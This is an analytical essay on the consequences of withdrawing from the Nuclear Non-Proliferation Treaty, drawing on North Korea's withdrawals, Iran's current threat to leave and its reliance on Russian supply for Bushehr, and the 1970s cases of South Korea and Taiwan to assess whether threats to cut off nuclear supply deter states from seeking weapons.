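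The Glenn amendment was also a poor bargaining tool. As Grimmett points out, it does not provide for lifting the sanctions once a country meets certain conditions. India could promise not to test again, but it could not undo the tests that triggered the sanctions, so Congress had to either leave them in place indefinitely or change the law. American officials set goals for India and Pakistan, including signing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and ending production of nuclear material for weapons, but Congress loosened the sanctions without waiting for them to do either.

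The restrictions on nuclear trade with India lasted much longer, until the 2008 exemption. One reason is probably that fewer American businesses were losing money from them. Another is that the United States could waive the Glenn penalties without the consent of other suppliers.

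## What followed when North Korea left the NPT, and what would Iran lose?

North Korea faced almost no consequences for more than three years after it announced its withdrawal in January 2003. The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear device. Other governments had little supply to cut off, because North Korea made its plutonium from its own uranium in a reactor it had built itself. Iran has more to lose, because Russia fuels Iran's only nuclear power station and is building two more reactors there. But Russia could probably keep the station running after a withdrawal, as long as Iran let IAEA inspectors stay at the site.

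### From the first notice to the second

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which promised it power reactors but never delivered them. Full-scope inspections began only in 1992. The inspectors' measurements suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the IAEA's board asked for access to two sites that North Korea had kept closed.

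North Korea gave notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, it cited two "extraordinary events": a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and the board's request, which North Korea said was based on intelligence fabricated by the United States. Most members of the Security Council thought these reasons inadequate. Four of the five permanent members and most of the others seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but China refused. The Council therefore only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, and North Korea ignored the call.

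The United States then negotiated directly. On 11 June 1993, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended its notice. The crisis returned the following spring, when it unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon before inspectors could take the measurements they needed. The United States was preparing to attack the site when former President Jimmy Carter met Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, in June 1994 and reported that he was willing to negotiate. (Bunn and Rhinelander also credit Carter's visit with the suspension, but that had come a year earlier.)

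The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze the Yongbyon reactor, two larger reactors it was building and its reprocessing plant, and it agreed to remain in the NPT. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. Light-water reactors need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import, so the deal would have given foreign suppliers leverage over its nuclear programme that they had never had.

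The United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build the reactors. The agreement protected the three countries by having KEDO deliver the main nuclear components only after North Korea had satisfied the IAEA about its past plutonium production.

The work ran years late, and KEDO did not pour the first concrete for a reactor building until August 2002. Two months later, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT.

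North Korea argued that it owed only one more day's notice, because it had used up the rest of the three months in 1993. This argument is weak because Article X does not provide for suspending a notice, and the Council can hardly use the notice period to consult and investigate if a state can use up all but one day of it ten years before leaving. If North Korea owed a new three months' notice, its withdrawal could have taken effect in April 2003 at the earliest. But the Council did nothing in those three months either. China again opposed any action and wanted negotiations instead, which it hosted from April. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, China's opposition kept the Council from even requiring North Korea to comply with the treaty while members considered its reasons for leaving.

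In October 2006, the Security Council responded to North Korea's first nuclear test by adopting Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty. North Korea did neither. By the time of the resolution, it had been making plutonium without inspectors for almost four years.

### What North Korea had to lose

North Korea had few foreign nuclear supplies in January 2003, and some of its benefits had already ended:

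- **The two KEDO reactors.** These were the only large item. Builders had barely started on the reactor buildings, and no nuclear components had reached the site.
- **Fuel oil.** This was the part of the deal that North Korea was actually receiving, and KEDO had stopped it two months before.
- **A small research reactor.** The Soviet Union had supplied it in the 1960s, but North Korea had received little or no new fuel for it since the Soviet Union collapsed.
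- **Technical help from the IAEA.** North Korea gave this up when it left the agency in June 1994.

North Korea made the plutonium for its bombs in the Yongbyon reactor, which did not depend on a foreign supplier. It had copied the reactor from a British one whose design was public. The reactor ran on natural uranium, so its fuel needed no enrichment, and Bunn and Rhinelander thought the uranium probably came largely from North Korea's own mines. The Soviet Union had trained North Korean nuclear scientists from the 1950s onwards, but nobody could take that training back.

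After North Korea withdrew, KEDO continued some construction on the reactors for most of 2003 and suspended it only in December. Its last workers left in January 2006, and it formally ended the project a few months later, with about a third of the work done and roughly $1.5 billion spent. North Korea refused to let KEDO remove its construction machinery and vehicles, worth about $45 million, so the suppliers lost these as well as their investment. They kept the nuclear components because they had not shipped them.

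North Korea is thus a poor test of whether a supply cut-off can deter a state from leaving. The United States and its partners had already stopped the oil to punish the enrichment programme, and staying in the treaty would not have restored it. The reactors were years from completion, and the Bush administration was openly hostile to the Agreed Framework, so North Korea had reason to doubt that it would ever get them.

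### Proposals for the next withdrawal

Bunn and Rhinelander warned in 2005 that other states might follow North Korea out of the NPT if it suffered no serious consequences. Several governments had already proposed responses to withdrawal at a 2004 meeting of the treaty's members, and they disagreed mainly about how much of a departing state's nuclear programme to restrict.

France argued that the Security Council could bar a state that left the NPT from using nuclear materials, facilities or technology it had acquired from others as a member, and that the state should return them to the suppliers. Germany proposed that a state in breach should not be able to withdraw at all. It also wanted everything a state had obtained because of its membership, including know-how, to stay under safeguards and in peaceful use forever. In 2005 the European Union took the broader position that safeguards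 should continue on all the nuclear material and plants a state had developed for peaceful purposes, whether imported or not.

These differences would have mattered a good deal in North Korea's case. The French rule would have covered very little, since even the Soviet research reactor arrived before North Korea joined the treaty. The German rule might have covered some later assistance, but most of the Soviet training also came too early. Only the European proposal would clearly have covered the Yongbyon reactor and its plutonium. It would also have been the hardest to enforce, because North Korea had expelled the inspectors and no supplier had a contractual claim to the plant.

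The United States concentrated on trade. Horn (2005), in *NPT Article X*, the American statement to that year's review conference, proposed that suppliers should:

1. suspend nuclear exports as soon as a state gives notice, if it is pursuing nuclear weapons or nuclear work without safeguards;
2. end supply to such a state once it has left;
3. seek to stop it using what they have already delivered, and have those items returned or eliminated;
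4. write these rights into their supply agreements, and consider adding a right of return to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines.

Under the first step of the United States' proposal, a state that left the NPT could still have bought reactor fuel if it kept full-scope safeguards and had no weapons programme, as it could under Section 128 of American law.

Horn also proposed that the IAEA's board look for ways to continue inspections after a withdrawal, promptly report any unresolved concerns to the Security Council, and consider suspending technical help. She pointed out that recovering supplied items had a precedent, because the IAEA's statute already lets the agency withdraw material and equipment from a state that breaks its safeguards agreement and does not correct the breach. This power covers only items supplied for the agency's own projects, and governments and companies sell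 most reactors directly.

Other proposals relied on the Security Council. A panel of former ministers and presidents appointed by the UN secretary-general wanted any notice of withdrawal to prompt immediate inspections, on the Council's orders if necessary. Experts organised by Stanford and Princeton universities wanted the Council to declare in advance that leaving the NPT to make weapons with material or plants acquired as a member was a threat to the peace, and to prepare escalating measures. Goldschmidt's standing rule on freezing and removing supplied items also relied on the Council. With a rule already in place, the Council would not have to start from nothing in the three months after a notice. But a permanent member that wanted to protect a particular state could still obstruct enforcement, as China did twice.

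The 2005 conference agreed on none of this.

### Resolution 1887

The Security Council took up parts of these proposals in September 2009, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1887 at a meeting that President Obama chaired. The resolution has four provisions on withdrawal:

- The Council undertakes to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, including the events that the state cites.
- It affirms that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.
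- It *encourages* suppliers to require a right of return, which would apply if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement or the IAEA's board finds it in non-compliance.
- It *urges* suppliers to require that safeguards continue on supplied items, and on material produced with them, if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement.

The third provision would give suppliers a broader right than Section 123 gives the United States, because a finding of non-compliance would trigger it even if the buyer kept its safeguards agreement in force.

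None of this forces a supplier to act. "Encourages" and "urges" introduce recommendations, and the Council did not adopt the resolution under Chapter VII of the Charter. A supplier that follows the advice gains a right against its customer but can choose not to use it. The first provision commits the Council only to a discussion, though it would make complete silence, as in 2003, harder to justify.

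The twelve countries of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative have since made similar proposals in working papers for the treaty's members. The initiative includes large exporters such as Canada and Japan, but also Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, which buy nuclear technology or may want to. Their support weakens the complaint that only suppliers want penalties for withdrawal.

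### Do the penalties rewrite Article X?

Many non-aligned states, including Iran, have resisted these proposals at review conferences. They argue that Article X gives every party a sovereign right to leave after three months and imposes no penalty for doing so. If leaving brings permanent inspections and the loss of equipment that a state has paid for, the other parties have in effect added conditions to the treaty. Adding conditions requires an amendment, which needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board, and binds only the states that ratify it. A review conference or a group of exporters cannot add conditions by declaration.

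Horn replied that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right", but that other states have a sovereign right to consider what it means for their own security. A state can still leave the treaty if its supplier stops selling it fuel. The supplier is only declining to continue a trade that it began because the buyer was a treaty member and accepted full-scope safeguards.

The reply is sound for future sales, since the NPT does not guarantee reactors even to its members. It is also sound for return rights and fallback safeguards in a supply contract, because the buyer accepted those terms when it signed. But it does not work for Germany's proposal to deny withdrawal to a state accused of a breach, because that would change the right to withdraw. It is also weak for the European proposal, at least where a state built a plant on its own and never promised a supplier to keep it under inspection. To continue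 inspecting that plant after the state left the treaty, other governments would need the state's consent or a binding order from the Security Council.

The treaty's members have not resolved the disagreement. The 2010 review conference was the last to agree on a final document, and its action plan contained no common response to withdrawal. The conference president reported that numerous states supported return clauses and fallback safeguards in supply contracts, but that views diverged. The 2015 conference failed over a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. The 2026 conference also ended without agreement, on 22 May. No state is committed to anything negotiators wrote about withdrawal in the drafts from those three conferences.

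### Iran's threat to leave

Iran has used the threat of withdrawal in bargaining for more than twenty years. Bunn and Rhinelander reported in 2005 that its negotiators sometimes told European governments that Iran would follow North Korea out of the treaty if they pressed it too hard.

Iran's threat to leave the NPT is more serious now, because the United States and Israel have attacked Iran twice, in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. In September, members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill to the board that sets the chamber's agenda, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has since suggested that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed (Sputnik, *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume*, 2026). In mid-November, Euronews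 judged that the US midterm elections had made a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being.

On 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, who heads the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said that withdrawal bills were already registered and that parliament could pass them urgently once the leadership decided (*Fars*, in the Russian parliament's newspaper Парламентская газета, 2026). The same day, a foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran was still a party to the treaty and had not decided to leave. He added that Iran consults Moscow and Beijing but makes its own national security decisions (*伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出*, Sputnik, 2026).

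A vote in parliament would not start the three months, because Iran would still have to send its notice.

### What Iran still buys

Iran has already lost most of what other states could withhold. It has no nuclear trade with the United States or Europe. The UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had suspended returned in 2025, adding to American and European sanctions. Its remaining nuclear supply comes from Russia and goes mostly to the Bushehr power plant.

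| Supply | Position in late 2026 | Effect of leaving the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and services for Bushehr 1 | Running, with new fuel loaded in November | Russia could continue if IAEA safeguards stayed on the plant |
| Bushehr 2 and 3 | Under construction, with the main equipment still in Russia | The suppliers' guidelines would tell Russia to stop, but it could refuse |
| Small modular reactors | A memorandum of understanding signed in September 2025 | The same |
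| American and European supply | None | None |

The working reactor has a capacity of 915 megawatts. Akbaba (2026), in *İran'da Buşehr Nükleer Santrali’nin birinci ünitesi yeniden faaliyetine başladı*, reported on 28 November that it was back on the grid after annual maintenance and refuelling and had produced 82.7 billion kilowatt-hours to date. That averages about 5.5 billion a year over the 15 years since it was first connected, or less than 2 per cent of Iran's electricity. Iran has had serious power shortages and would miss the reactor, but could manage without it.

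The timing also helps Iran, because a reactor that has just refuelled can run for about a year. If Russia had stopped deliveries on the day of that report, the loss would not have affected the station until late 2027, unless it needed parts or specialists sooner. After that, Iran could not easily replace Russian fuel, because its enrichment plants never had the capacity to supply a reactor of this size and the attacks of 2025 badly damaged them.

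In the short run, Iran may find it harder to do without Russian staff than without fuel. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, evacuated hundreds of them from the Bushehr plant during this year's war. By 10 August the first five had returned, bringing the number of Russian specialists there to 25, and Rosatom hoped to have 100 by the autumn, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). In November its chief executive announced an increase to 300, according to Press TV's *Rosatom to increase personnel at Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant to 300* (2026). Rosatom was adding staff while Iranian politicians openly discussed withdrawal, which suggests it was not greatly worried about having to leave.

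The two unfinished reactors are Iran's largest potential loss. Builders poured the first concrete for unit 2 in 2019, and Iran aims to start the reactor in 2029. In May 2026, according to World Nuclear News, Rosatom's head said the reactor vessel and related equipment for unit 2 were more than 60 per cent complete, the steam generators were half complete, and shipping would begin in 2027. Until then, Russia can withhold the most valuable parts by not shipping them, as KEDO did. After delivery, it would have to ask Iran to return them. Iran also wants 20 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2041, about twenty times what it has, and it has no realistic supplier except Russia and perhaps China.

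### Would Russia have to stop?

The NPT would still bar Russia from making nuclear exports without safeguards. Iran's full-scope safeguards agreement would lapse on the day Iran left the treaty, so Russia would have to stop shipping fuel unless Iran accepted an item-specific agreement for Bushehr. Iran might well accept one, since it has given inspectors periodic access to Bushehr since the strikes of 2025, while refusing to let them into the bombed sites (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). After leaving, it could continue to allow inspections at the power station and keep its enrichment sites closed.

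The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a stricter rule, under which members should supply only states with full-scope safeguards. Russia defended its supplies to Kudankulam in India by relying on an agreement from 1988. It could not do the same for Iran, because that agreement dates from 1995, three years after the cut-off for exempting older contracts. Russia could still argue that fuel and parts for Bushehr 1 are essential to the safety of an existing plant, as it did with fuel for Tarapur, although the argument is again weaker for fuel than for parts. The safety exception would not cover units 2 and 3, because a reactor that has never run does not need new equipment to operate safely.

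But the guidelines are voluntary, and Russia has continued its nuclear cooperation with Iran despite a finding of non-compliance. The IAEA's board made that finding on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The group's members say they support suspending nuclear exports in such a case, but Rosatom signed the memorandum on small reactors three months later and has continued to build units 2 and 3. Russia therefore seems unlikely to stop if Iran lawfully withdraws from the treaty.

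The restored UN sanctions do not close this route either. Resolution 1737 of 2006, the first to impose nuclear sanctions on Iran, exempts light-water reactor equipment and low-enriched uranium in finished fuel assemblies, which is what Bushehr uses. Russia and China also do not accept that these sanctions are back in force. The Security Council could order a complete cut-off under Chapter VII, but Russia could veto it. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council, with Russia and China voting against. The Arms Control Association considers action by the Council unlikely.

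Russia therefore has a legal duty to insist on safeguards at Bushehr, but probably no enforceable duty to leave. It could even argue that staying helps non-proliferation. Russia supplied the fuel on condition that Iran return it once spent, and that condition would survive Iran's exit from the NPT because it comes from the two countries' own agreement. If Russia stopped supplying fuel, Iran would have less reason to return the spent fuel and the plutonium in it. The United States had the same problem with India at Tarapur.

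Russia may also have its own reasons to stop deliveries. It does not want another nuclear-armed state near its southern border, and Iran's withdrawal would embarrass Russia after it had defended Iran at the IAEA. Russia could slow the work at Bushehr without announcing a penalty, by citing staff safety or manufacturing delays. Iran could not be sure in advance that Russia would keep delivering.

### The larger costs of leaving

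Losing Bushehr is probably a minor consideration for Iran's leaders. Withdrawal could give the United States and Israel a reason or a pretext to attack again, particularly while inspectors cannot account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. No supplier could demand the return of that stock, because Iran enriched it itself.

Iran would also put its relations with China at risk. China bought most of Iran's oil exports before this year's war, and losing that trade would hurt Iran far more than losing one power station. But no nuclear supply rule requires China to stop buying Iranian oil, and China did not punish North Korea for leaving the NPT in 2003.

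Withdrawal would also weaken Iran's diplomatic position, because it could no longer threaten to leave the treaty. Iran can still offer to readmit inspectors in exchange for sanctions relief, and President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that it was willing to accept verification as part of a wider agreement. It could make a similar offer from outside the treaty, as North Korea did.

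## Does the threat of losing supply keep states from seeking nuclear weapons?

The threat of losing supply has probably kept states from seeking nuclear weapons, but mainly those that also relied on the United States for their defence, so the effect of nuclear supply alone is hard to isolate. The best evidence comes from South Korea and Taiwan. In the 1970s, both stopped work that could have led to a bomb after the United States threatened their reactor programmes. Neither was trying to leave the NPT, so these cases are evidence of how governments respond to the threat of a cut-off in general, and only indirect evidence of how they would respond if it were the penalty for withdrawal.

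### South Korea, 1972 to 1976

South Korea's government under President Park Chung-hee probably began planning for nuclear weapons in 1972. The Nixon administration had decided two years earlier to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country, and Park doubted that the rest would stay. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, uses declassified American records to show that South Korea then negotiated with France for a small reprocessing plant, which it described as a research facility. Robert Ingersoll, the US deputy secretary of state, pointed out that the plant could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran without interruption, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

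South Korea was also buying power reactors. The American company Westinghouse was building the first one at Kori and was due to build a second. Canada was negotiating to sell a CANDU, a reactor that runs on natural uranium.

Canada used its reactor sale to bring South Korea into the NPT. In January 1975 its foreign minister wrote that Canada would export the reactor only if South Korea joined, according to *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76* (Choi 2013). South Korea ratified the treaty that spring, and Canadian diplomats told the American embassy that their pressure was the main reason. This is unusually direct evidence that a supplier can trade a reactor for treaty membership. But joining did not end South Korea's weapons programme. The country kept negotiating for the French plant, and State Department officials worried that its promises were only "paper assurances".

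The United States asked South Korea to cancel the plant in August 1975. South Korea refused, offered to let Americans inspect it, and complained that Japan was doing the same thing without having ratified the NPT. In November two senior State Department officials, Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, advised Henry Kissinger to apply more pressure. Ambassador Richard Sneider delivered the resulting warnings to the South Korean prime minister on 9 December:

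1. The United States could withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in export credits for the second reactor at Kori.
2. It would not let South Korea reprocess American fuel.
3. Buying the French plant would affect future nuclear cooperation between the two governments.

Habib and Lord deliberately left stronger measures out of the plan, including breaking the existing contracts to supply fuel for the two Kori reactors, stopping all private nuclear trade, and threatening the alliance. The United States threatened the financing of the next reactor South Korea wanted, but never the fuel cut-off that a state would face today if it left the NPT and lost its full-scope safeguards.

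Congress made this threat believable, because its committees had already warned that they would probably not approve the credits unless South Korea cancelled the plant. Canada helped by delaying the signing of its own reactor contract. If it had not, South Korea might have expected to replace any American reactors it lost. Habib and Lord acknowledged that other suppliers reduced American leverage, and French companies were already discussing the sale of two power reactors. France would not itself cancel the reprocessing contract, but its representative to the IAEA said it would let South Korea withdraw if the French company Saint-Gobain recovered its termination costs. *Falling-out of nuclear suppliers*, a study of the French side of the affair, concludes that the United States had to persuade allies to give up profitable exports before its non-proliferation policy could work.

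Park then gave way quickly. On 26 December he shelved the plant for six months while the two governments discussed nuclear cooperation. Canada signed its agreement on 26 January 1976, and South Korea cancelled the French contract three days later. Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that they had dealt the programme a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

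That was too optimistic. Park suspended the whole weapons programme in December 1976, but some of the work continued, as the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* describes. One reason was that the United States planned to withdraw more troops and its nuclear weapons from South Korea.

### Was it the reactors or the alliance?

Choi argues that Park used the programme as a bargaining chip. South Korea was years from a bomb and lacked the main facilities to make one, so Park had little to lose by trading the programme for a firmer American commitment. In June 1975 he told the *Washington Post* that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. In August the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told Park that he expected no basic change in American troop levels until 1977. Schlesinger also warned that a South Korean bomb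 was the only thing that could undermine the two countries' political relationship.

Han (2023), in *The Failed Plan*, disagrees. He finds no sign in the American documents that the two governments traded a security commitment for the end of the programme. On his account, export controls kept South Korea from getting plutonium, and the offer of civil nuclear help gave it a reason to accept this. The January talks covered reactor design, fuel fabrication, safety and other work that would not bring South Korea closer to a bomb.

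The timing supports Han's account. Schlesinger gave his assurance in August, but South Korea kept refusing to cancel the plant for another three months. It changed its position within three weeks of the warning about credits. But the written record probably understates how much the alliance mattered. Habib and Lord wanted American diplomats to keep telling South Korea that cancelling the plant was important for the whole relationship, and a government that relied on American troops would have understood that the troops could be at stake. Some records of the decisive weeks were also still classified when Burr published his collection.

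The continued work after 1976 is further evidence that the threat of losing supply was not enough on its own. The threat to the reactors helped stop a particular purchase, but it did not remove Park's reason for wanting a bomb.

### Taiwan, 1973 to 1988

Taiwan depended on the United States even more heavily, and the United States intervened more deeply. American officials were concerned about a research reactor supplied by Canada, the same model as India's CIRUS. In 1972 American intelligence estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

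*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes a series of confrontations in which Taiwan made a promise and the United States later saw reason to ask for another.

| Year | What the United States found | What Taiwan promised or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Talks with Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant | Dropped the plan |
| 1976 | A secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology | Promised to stop all reprocessing activities |
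| 1977 | Contact with a Dutch company about reprocessing, and research better suited to weapons than to power | Ended the deal, closed a laboratory and suspended the research reactor |
| 1978 | Signs of secret work on enrichment | Promised that it was doing no enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production |
| 1988 | A new shielded facility that could be used to extract plutonium | Had to dismantle it and shut the reactor for good |

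The American terms for restarting Taiwan's research reactor in 1977 show how much a supplier could obtain from a dependent customer. The State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) records that the United States asked Taiwan to ship all the reactor's spent fuel to a place of America's choosing, at Taiwan's expense, and to let American staff keep unlimited access to every nuclear facility on the island. Canada had supplied the fuel, and the United States did not need a return right to negotiate its removal. India, by contrast, kept the American fuel from its Tarapur plant.

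The threat of a cut-off became explicit in 1978, after Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. In September Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, wrote to Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, that research on enriching uranium with lasers had raised serious doubts about further American nuclear exports. The letter mentioned a pending licence for Taiwan's next power reactors. Chiang was angry, but he sent the assurances within a week.

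Three months later the United States announced that it would recognise the government in Beijing and let its defence treaty with Taiwan expire. One senior official argued that Taiwan no longer needed to keep its promise strictly, but American inspectors who visited in May 1979 found the staff "highly cooperative" and apparently saw no suspicious research. This suggests that the treaty was not the only thing restraining Taiwan. Taiwan still needed American reactors and fuel, but it also still hoped for American weapons and political support, so this is only modest evidence that the threat of losing nuclear supply restrained it.

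Taiwan's later work also shows that a threat is of little use unless the supplier can detect cheating. Taiwan built the new facility even though American inspectors had been visiting for years. The CIA had also recruited agents inside the research institute, and in January 1988 the institute's deputy director disappeared with his family. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's removal of this key figure forced Taiwan to turn its research away from weapons.

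### Why successful threats are hard to see

South Korea and Taiwan had already started weapons programmes, so they are weak evidence on whether the threat of losing supply keeps states from starting one. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions works best on governments that never start a programme. The governments the United States ends up sanctioning are mostly those that expected sanctions and went ahead anyway, so they are the least likely to give in.

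Suppose 20 governments, 15 of which depend heavily on the United States, would try to build a bomb if nobody punished them. The United States credibly threatens sanctions, and 12 of the dependent governments decide not to start. The other eight go ahead, including all five that do not depend heavily on the United States. The United States then sanctions all eight, and one stops.

The sanctions that the United States imposed succeeded in one of eight cases (12.5 per cent), but the policy as a whole kept or turned 13 of the 20 governments (65 per cent) away from nuclear weapons.

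The example also shows why the argument is difficult to prove. If only eight governments had ever wanted a bomb, the researcher would see the same eight programmes and the same single success, even though the threat had deterred nobody. A low success rate for sanctions is therefore consistent with either a very effective threat or a nearly useless one. Distinguishing between the two requires other evidence of how many governments would have started programmes without the threat.

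Miller looks for this effect by comparing countries around the world between 1950 and 2000, and by using a data set of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that states started weapons programmes less often after the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the penalties into law and the United States began to use them regularly. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen programmes began between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have begun since, a drop from about one every two years to perhaps one every fifteen. The states that depended most on the United States were the least likely to start one.

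The fall in the number of states seeking nuclear weapons is weak evidence by itself, because over the same period most states joined the NPT, suppliers tightened their export rules, and the Cold War ended. The link with dependence on the United States is stronger evidence, since a general change in attitudes should have affected isolated states too. But states that depend on the United States for trade and weapons often also have its military protection, so they have less need for a bomb. Such statistics cannot fully separate the effect of fearing the loss of American support from the effect of the security it provides.

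Specialists have generally found the argument persuasive. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9* on Miller's later book, Julia MacDonald called the emphasis on American sanctions convincing. Cleary is much more pessimistic about American influence in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, which reviews cases from the 1970s in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Cleary studied governments that already wanted to make their own fuel, and Miller also expects pressure to work badly once a government is committed. Pakistan, which kept enriching uranium after the United States cut its aid in 1979, fits both accounts.

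The main limitation of Miller's results for judging a penalty attached to the NPT is that the sanctions he counts include the loss of military and economic aid as well as nuclear exports. His results support the claim that dependent states fear a break with the United States, but they do not show that the loss of reactor fuel alone would have deterred them.

### Do reactors tempt states or restrain them?

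A supplier can threaten to withhold nuclear help only if it has been giving some, and that help may itself make a bomb easier to build. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann made this case in a 2009 article, *Spreading Temptation*, and a 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*. He collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received more help were statistically more likely to seek weapons, especially if they later faced a military threat. Civil programmes train scientists and provide materials, which makes a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to succeed.

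Critics replied in *International Security* in 2010. One difficulty is the direction of cause and effect, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civil agreements. South Korea's interest in the French plant is an example. Another difficulty is that the agreements cover very different things. Matthew Kroenig attributes most of the danger to sensitive help, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants, and much less to ordinary reactors. Fuhrmann tried to account for the first problem in his statistics and case studies, but this is hard to do when governments hide their intentions.

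*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepted that power programmes increase a country's technical ability, but argued that they also attract foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect, and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

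Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right about different stages of a nuclear programme. The agreements Fuhrmann studied include training and research reactors, which can help a weapons programme and which a country can easily do without. Miller looked at countries that were building or running power stations. Suppliers have little leverage over a country that has gained knowledge from one research reactor, and much more over a country that gets a third of its electricity from imported nuclear fuel. This would also explain why the United States had so much influence over South Korea in 1975, when South Korea was about to start relying on nuclear power and needed foreign money to do it.

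If so, suppliers strengthen the penalty by selling reactors and fuel, and weaken it by selling the means to make fuel.

### Can a state build what it cannot buy?

A cut-off can punish a government for seeking a bomb, and it can deny the government the equipment to make one. R. Scott Kemp's 2014 article *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* challenges the second effect. Kemp studied the history of gas centrifuges in 20 countries. These fast-spinning tubes separate the lighter uranium isotope from the heavier one, and simple designs from the 1960s are good enough to make material for weapons. Kemp found that small teams had often developed such designs without significant foreign help, using ordinary engineering skills and machine tools. He concluded that many developing countries could do the same, and that export controls would not hold back a determined government forever.

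Lisa Langdon Koch's 2019 article *Frustration and Delay* argues that supplier controls hindered weapons programs. As suppliers tightened their rules, she writes, governments seeking weapons had to turn to smugglers, substitutes or slow development at home, which led to mistakes and dead ends. Some governments eventually succeeded, but they spent more time and money than if they could have bought what they wanted openly.

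Kemp's and Koch's findings can both be true, because Kemp's evidence is about what a capable team can do, while Koch's is about what happened to actual programmes, many of which were poorly managed and had to work in secret. The delay can also be short, as Britain found when it tried to stop Pakistan from buying inverters.

Delay is most useful when other pressure can work in the meantime. The loss of the French plant did not change Park's mind about nuclear weapons, but it left him without a source of plutonium while American diplomats argued with him. A government that has decided to build its own centrifuges would not need to wait for a supplier, so the threat of a cut-off could still make the bomb expensive but could not prevent it.

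### What would leaving cost South Korea today?

South Korea is a useful test because it has a large nuclear industry, a nuclear-armed neighbour and a serious public debate about building a bomb. In a 2021 poll that Han cites, 60.1 per cent of South Koreans supported having one.

At the end of 2024, South Korea had 26 power reactors, a few of them idle while awaiting new licences. Nuclear power produced about 189 terawatt-hours that year, just under a third of the country's electricity. South Korea makes its own fuel assemblies, but it imports its uranium and has no commercial enrichment plant. If it left the NPT without keeping full-scope safeguards, it would risk losing all its foreign supply.

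How long the reactors could run depends mostly on how much enriched uranium is already in the country. Uranium waiting at a foreign enrichment plant would not help, because its owner might not be able to collect it. The estimates below rest on four assumptions:

- all foreign suppliers stop on the same day;
- each reactor needs new fuel every 18 months, and the refuelling dates are evenly spread;
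- South Korea uses its stock to refuel each reactor when it is due, and runs it normally until then;
- the few heavy-water reactors at Wolsong, which use natural uranium and produce less than a tenth of the total, can be ignored.

| Enriched uranium in stock | Normal output lasts | Output falls to half after | Last reactor stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 9 months | 18 months |
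| One year's use | 12 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| Two years' use | 24 months | 33 months | 42 months |

South Korea could stretch these periods by running the reactors only in winter and summer, when demand is highest. It could also build up its stock before giving notice, and perhaps during the three months that followed.

Burr cites South Korean sources who thought the country could produce a testable nuclear device in six to nine months. If they were right, and South Korea held a year's worth of reactor fuel, it could test a bomb before a fuel cut-off closed any of its reactors. The penalty would therefore have to deter the government in advance, by making it fear shortages two or three years away.

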